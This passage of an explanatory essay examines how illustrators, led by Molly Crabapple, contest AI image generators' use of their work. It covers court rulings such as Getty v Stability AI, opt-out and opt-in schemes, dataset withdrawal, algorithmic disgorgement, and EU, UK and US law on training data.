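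U.S. courts have therefore not yet decided whether Stable Diffusion's training was "mass copyright violation". Crabapple's argument is serious, and it is strongest on the harm to illustrators' market, but no court has yet accepted it in a case about an image generator.

### Is the finished model a copy?

If a model were a copy of the pictures it was trained on, an artist could sue wherever someone distributed it. The photo agency Getty Images tested a similar argument against Stability AI in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because the training had taken place outside the UK, but it continued to claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

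Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim in November 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she saw evidence that Stability AI had trained on Getty's pictures, and she agreed with Getty that downloading the model in the UK counted as importing it. But she found that the model's weights store no copies and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. Getty won a small part of its trademark claim, over watermarks that appeared in some generated pictures.

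This finding against artists is weaker than it looks. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed the model stored copies. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy without containing copies of the works, so nobody asked the judge to decide the legal effect of the few pictures that Stable Diffusion has memorised.

A Munich court did face that question the same month, in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, the German music rights society, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics, and OpenAI replied that its model held only statistical knowledge. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the court ruled that a work fixed in a model's numerical values is still a copy if a technical process can make it perceptible again. To use this reasoning, Crabapple would have to get a model to reproduce one of her drawings,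 not just a "robot knockoff" of her style.

Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that the judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The case went to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, artists could challenge a model in Britain even if the developer trained it abroad.

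### Is copyright the right remedy?

Some critics of AI companies think artists should not want to win through copyright. The novelist Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, argues that a right to control training would do illustrators little good because a handful of companies dominate the markets they sell to. He says publishers and studios would use their standard contracts to make artists sign over the new right, then license it to AI companies and lay off artists anyway. Doctorow compares granting the right to giving a bullied child more lunch money. He says copyright has expanded steadily since 1976, while creative workers' share of the media industry's income has fallen to its lowest level ever.

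He also thinks a ban on training would be too broad, since search engines and researchers also copy pages to analyse them, which the law allows. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a similar argument about image generators in 2023. She warned that expanding copyright could leave the large companies that already squeeze artists in control of the technology. On the group's podcast, she also described her ideal AI as using data "sourced in a consensual way".

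In *ARTificial*, a Yale Law Journal essay, Mantegna (2024) agrees that AI companies have appropriated artists' work unethically, but doubts that copyright would get artists paid. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the law favours those with more money. Class actions spread the cost, but members have little control over strategy and may lose the right to sue separately. Getty, a large company, complained of spending "millions of pounds" on pursuing a single developer, according to *AI firm Stability AI wins High Court case against Getty Images*.

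Crabapple told Marketplace that AI companies went after artists because other industries had more money and "meaner lawyers". Disney and Universal, which have such lawyers, sued Midjourney in 2025, but Doctorow warns that those lawyers work for the studios rather than for artists.

How far his objection applies depends on who owns the pictures. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, Ortiz (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that LAION's list included both her fine art and her clients' copyrighted work. A payment for training on her film designs would go first to a studio. Crabapple is better placed with any drawing she has kept the rights to, though a magazine could demand those rights as a condition of her next commission.

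Doctorow seems too confident in claiming that training is plainly legal now, since an appeals court has ruled otherwise in at least one case. Instead of a new right over training, he wants workers across an industry to negotiate together, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in their 2023 strike. But most illustrators are freelancers, and US antitrust law can treat freelancers who agree on prices as a cartel. They would need a new law to bargain together, just as they would to gain a right over training.

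Artists now have few legal tools besides copyright. They have no contract with the developers that scraped their work. Many states let people sue over commercial use of their names, but Ortiz noted that such claims often fail because federal copyright law overrides them. Copyright at least makes a developer justify copying a picture without permission, and the *Bartz* settlement shows that copyright claims can lead to substantial payments, though Anthropic paid for piracy rather than training.

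Ortiz, herself a plaintiff, called lawsuits "an important counterbalance" but told the senators that they "may not be enough". She asked Congress for an express right to sue over training without consent, with statutory damages. Artists would need this right less if existing copyright law clearly covered training.

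## Opt-outs, voluntary datasets and legal limits

Crabapple made demands of AI companies before any artist had sued them. In her December 2022 op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, she called for LAION-5B and similar datasets to be deleted and rebuilt with only "voluntarily submitted work". She also wanted companies to withdraw models trained on copyrighted art. Her later demands mostly concern the people who publish, buy or exhibit pictures.

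### From deletion to boycott

In May 2023, Crabapple published an open letter with Marisa Mazria Katz, who ran the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting. They asked artists, publishers, journalists, editors and union leaders to pledge not to replace human-made art with generated images. The letter did not ask anyone to delete a dataset or pass a law. Mazria Katz presented refusing generated images as a choice open to newsrooms. "There is a narrative that this technology is impossible to stop," she said, according to Artnet News' *Molly Crabapple Has Posted an Open Letter by 1,000 Cultural Luminaries*. "This is not true."

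The nearly 1,000 early signatories included the author Naomi Klein and the MSNBC commentator Chris Hayes. The final total is unclear. Crabapple told Marketplace in June 2023 that there were about 7,000 signatories, but The Atlantic reported nearly 4,000 in 2024 and Hyperallergic more than 4,000 in 2025. The number of signatures on a letter does not usually fall, so 7,000 was probably too high.

In the Marketplace interview, Crabapple also asked the public to call out publications that used generated images, and asked elected officials to "legislate these creatures". She did not say what the law should require.

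By 2025 Crabapple was asking people to start with the organisations they belonged to, however small. At a workshop in Manhattan, she and the tech editor Edward Ongweso Jr encouraged members to pass rules against using AI for any task, including drafting statements. She also recommended mocking companies that advertise with generated pictures: "Tell them it looks uncool." She told Hyperallergic that she had seen companies back down. Her op-ed gives one example, the drawing program Clip Studio Paint, which dropped a generative feature after its users protested. But those users were the program's customers, and a magazine's readers may care less about who drew the pictures.

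In February 2026, Crabapple told CBS News that museums, galleries and auction houses should not buy or display AI art trained on other artists' work without consent or compensation. More than 6,000 other artists had already signed a letter asking Christie's to cancel an AI auction that included work by Refik Anadol, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction* (2025).

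The demand to museums is narrower than the publishing pledge. A museum could show AI art if the artists whose work trained the model had agreed and been paid, while the pledge makes no such exception. This fits Crabapple's distinction between illustrators and gallery artists. A magazine that runs a generated picture takes a commission from an illustrator, however the developer got its training data, but a museum that buys an AI installation is rarely replacing an illustrator.

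### What happens to an artist who does nothing

An opt-out rule lets a company use an artist's work unless she objects, while an opt-in rule requires her agreement first. If the artist who drew the Aleppo skyline never hears that a company is building a dataset, the company may use her drawing only under an opt-out rule. Crabapple's demand for "voluntarily submitted work" is therefore a demand for opt-in, although she does not use the word.

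Stability AI offered artists an opt-out, saying it would honour requests made through the search site Have I Been Trained. According to Document Journal, Crabapple thought such schemes still left artists with time-consuming paperwork, which is hardest for working-class artists to take on.

The early figures support her. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* reports that the site recorded more than 80 million opt-outs within a few months, but only about 40,000 came from individual artists. Platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation had opted out the rest in bulk. The 80 million covered only about 3.5% of the 2.3 billion images used to train Stable Diffusion. Artists had to upload their pictures one at a time and mark every match. At a minute per image and $15 an hour, opting out 100 million images would take $25 million worth of unpaid work.

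An opt-out also doesn't change models that developers have already trained. The developer can leave the drawing out of its next model, but the current one doesn't hold the drawing as a separate file that can be deleted. Copies of the drawing on other websites may stay in the training data too. As a reader commented beneath the article, someone can also take a model whose developer respected every opt-out and train it further on a small collection of one artist's pictures to imitate her.

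Artists can also try to keep crawlers away from their own websites with robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists. More than 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, so people who were already worried about AI may be over-represented.

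The researchers then checked more than 1,100 artists' websites. Squarespace, one of the most popular hosts, has a button for refusing AI crawlers, but only 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had switched it on. Some may not have minded AI training, but many probably did not know about the button. Carbonmade, a smaller host, refuses two AI crawlers by default, and every artist's site there refused them. The default setting had far more effect on whether sites refused crawlers than the preferences artists expressed in the survey.

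Refusing a crawler works to some extent. When Liu and colleagues set up test websites, most of the big companies' training crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt, with ByteDance's Bytespider the main exception. But an illustrator's drawings often appear on a magazine's website, where the publisher can allow crawling without asking the illustrator. The researchers found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker and Vanity Fair.

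### The cost of asking first

Asking everyone in advance would be expensive. If it took a developer one minute per image to find the owner and get an answer, with staff paid the same $15 an hour, asking about Stable Diffusion's training images would cost:

2,300,000,000 images × 1 minute × $15 an hour ≈ $575 million

That is more than half of what investors thought Stability AI was worth in 2022, and it excludes licence fees. An unlabelled picture that someone reposted on Pinterest would probably take longer than one minute.

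A sensible company would go to a stock agency that can license millions of pictures in one contract, rather than ask image by image. It would have little reason to write to an illustrator with 1,000 drawings. An opt-in rule could therefore send most of the money to large owners of images and leave the market to developers rich enough to pay them. Some respondents to the UK government's consultation on AI and copyright also worried about who would gain from licensing, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

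Crabapple's proposal avoids part of this cost because artists would submit their own work, so the developer would not have to find them. The dataset would be much smaller, so the generator would probably be worse. She might not consider a worse generator a drawback, since she told Marketplace that generators look "quasi good" only because of the quantity of data behind them.

Someone would still have to check that contributors to a voluntary dataset were submitting their own pictures, or a stranger could submit Crabapple's drawings without her permission. Buschek and Thorp, writing for the research project Knowing Machines, calculated that looking at every image in LAION-5B for one second would take a full-time worker 781 years. At that rate, a voluntary dataset a hundredth of the size would take one worker nearly eight years, which a modest team could manage.

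Collective licensing could make it cheaper to seek artists' permission. An organisation would sign for thousands of artists, as music rights societies do for songwriters, so illustrators would not have to negotiate alone. This would protect consent only if each artist had chosen to join.

The cost of opt-in is a good reason to expect fewer and smaller generators, but a weaker reason to let companies take work without permission. Businesses do not usually get materials free just because they can't afford them.

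### Deleting a dataset or a model

LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 because of child sexual abuse images, not because artists had not consented. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 1,008 suspect links in the dataset. LAION described the withdrawal as temporary (LAION, 2023) and released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (LAION, 2024).

The replacement has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. LAION compared the links in the old dataset with records from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 of them. It also removed links to private information about children and millions of others that its filters rated as probably unsafe. It added nothing new and did not ask artists for permission. A drawing of Aleppo that was in the old dataset would most likely be in the new one.

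Tech Policy Press reported that within two weeks of the withdrawal, several websites that let people search LAION had shut down their tools. Artists therefore lost a way to find out whether their work was in the data.

Thiel's report also recommended that generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face in August 2024. This is the closest anyone has come to withdrawing a model as Crabapple asked, but it had limited effect because people who had already downloaded the file could keep using it.

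To force the withdrawal of data from AI models, Crabapple favours algorithmic disgorgement, in which a regulator makes a company destroy a model built on data it should not have had. She told Document Journal that in her "best-case scenario" the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would make AI companies do this and retrain on "fully consenting data". She cited Weight Watchers, which had to destroy algorithms trained on children's data.

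The precedent exists, and in a 2021 case closer to hers, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from users' photographs. But both cases concerned privacy and what companies had told their customers. The FTC does not enforce copyright, so it would have to show that scraping art was an unfair or deceptive business practice. A US court can order the destruction of infringing copies, so the artists' class action could also lead to a model's deletion if the judge treats the model as an infringing copy. No regulator is known to have ordered the deletion of an image generator because artists had not consented.

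### What lawmakers require

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets a company copy work for text and data mining if it can lawfully access the work and the owner has not opted out. For work online, the opt-out must be machine-readable, which is one reason Kneschke lost his appeal. Developers need authorisation only if the owner has opted out, although UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* describes the EU's AI Act as requiring them to get it from copyright holders. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the main datasets and websites rather than individual artists, so it gives artists much less credit than LAION's public list did.

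In December 2024 the British government also proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, but most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea. In March 2026 the government said this was no longer its preferred option, and it has not chosen another. Existing British law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial generator in Britain generally needs a licence. Companies can avoid needing one by training abroad, as Stability AI did. In October 2026 Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee for culture and media, complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) that ministers had still not said what regulation they planned. Australia was then considering an opt-out exception, according to International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*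 (2026).

The United States has no federal statute specifically on AI training, so judges are deciding the matter under fair use. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change this. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted work without express prior consent. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand a developer's records to find out whether it had used their work. Some members of Congress have instead considered exempting training from copyright, according to the campaigners quoted in script.ie's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026).

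| Law or bill | Prior consent | Credit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive and AI Act | Only if the owner has opted out | No, only a general summary of sources | No |
| Current UK law | Yes, for commercial training in Britain | No | If the owner asks for it in a licence |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (US bill) | Yes | No | Damages if the company did not ask |
| TRAIN Act (US bill) | No | No, but owners can demand records | No |

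The first of the US bills comes closest to Crabapple's demand for voluntary data, but it would not require companies to name artists.

The largest recent campaign by American artists asks for less than Crabapple does. In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, which the US record industry started, published a declaration called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Its supporters want AI companies to get licences, and say that this way "it is possible to have it all", as Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reports. Crabapple would agree that AI companies are stealing, but she also wants existing models withdrawn and newspapers to stop using generated illustrations. There is no evidence that she signed the declaration.

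The campaign also wants creators to keep a right to opt out of AI training, according to Local 802 AFM, the New York musicians' union. A musician whose record label owns her recordings could need this right to stop the label from licensing them without asking her. Illustrators who have signed their rights away to a publisher have the same problem. The demand therefore need not mean a European-style opt-out, where silence counts as permission.

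### A generator trained only on licensed work

If a company trained a generator only on drawings that illustrators had submitted voluntarily, named every contributor and paid them royalties, it would answer Crabapple's complaints about consent, credit and compensation. But a magazine editor could still use the generator to illustrate a page for a few pennies instead of hiring an illustrator.

In 2023, Marketplace asked Crabapple whether generators could coexist ethically with artists, or whether artists could benefit from using them. She said no, because uploading your work to a generator is "training it to compete with you". She was talking about generators in general, but her reason applies equally to one trained on licensed work. Marketplace mentioned Ascendant Art, a new company that promised royalties to artists who submitted work for training, but Crabapple did not comment on it in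 the interview.

This is hard to reconcile with her comment to Document Journal a month earlier that the best case would be for companies to retrain their generators on data used with consent. She may have meant that consent was the minimum companies owed artists.

Individual consent cannot protect illustrators' commissions. If one of a magazine's two illustrators licenses her drawings to the generator and the other refuses, both lose their commissions when the magazine switches to generated pictures, but only the first gets royalties. Each illustrator therefore has a reason to license her work, even if they would all be better off refusing together. The boycott addresses this problem more directly than a voluntary dataset because its supporters ask the magazine not to switch.

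Anadol and his team assemble their own datasets, including one of 75 million flower images that he showed PBS News Hour, and he says they always start with permission. His installation at the Museum of Modern Art was 24 feet across, and no magazine would have commissioned an illustrator to draw it. If his permissions cover the artists whose work he uses, neither the charge of theft nor the objection about lost commissions has much force against him. CBS reported Crabapple's criticism of art made with models trained without consent, but not her opinion of Anadol's datasets.

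Other artists say generators do benefit them. In September 2023, more than 70 of them signed an open letter to Congress, published as Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023). They wrote that they used AI tools daily to make new work, and that the tools opened art to people without money, able bodies or the right connections. Some artists in the same consultation feared that heavy regulation would shut out small creators, according to American University Washington College of Law's *New InfoJustice blog on Creative Commons article* (2023).

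The letter is good evidence that some artists find generators useful, but not all its signatories were independent of the industry. Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis co-founded Runway, which the artists in the class action later sued. The signatories accepted that concerns about artists' labour "cannot be ignored", but they did not say how to protect illustrators' commissions. If a generator were trained only on licensed work, the signatories could go on making art with it, but Crabapple's friends could still lose book cover commissions to it.
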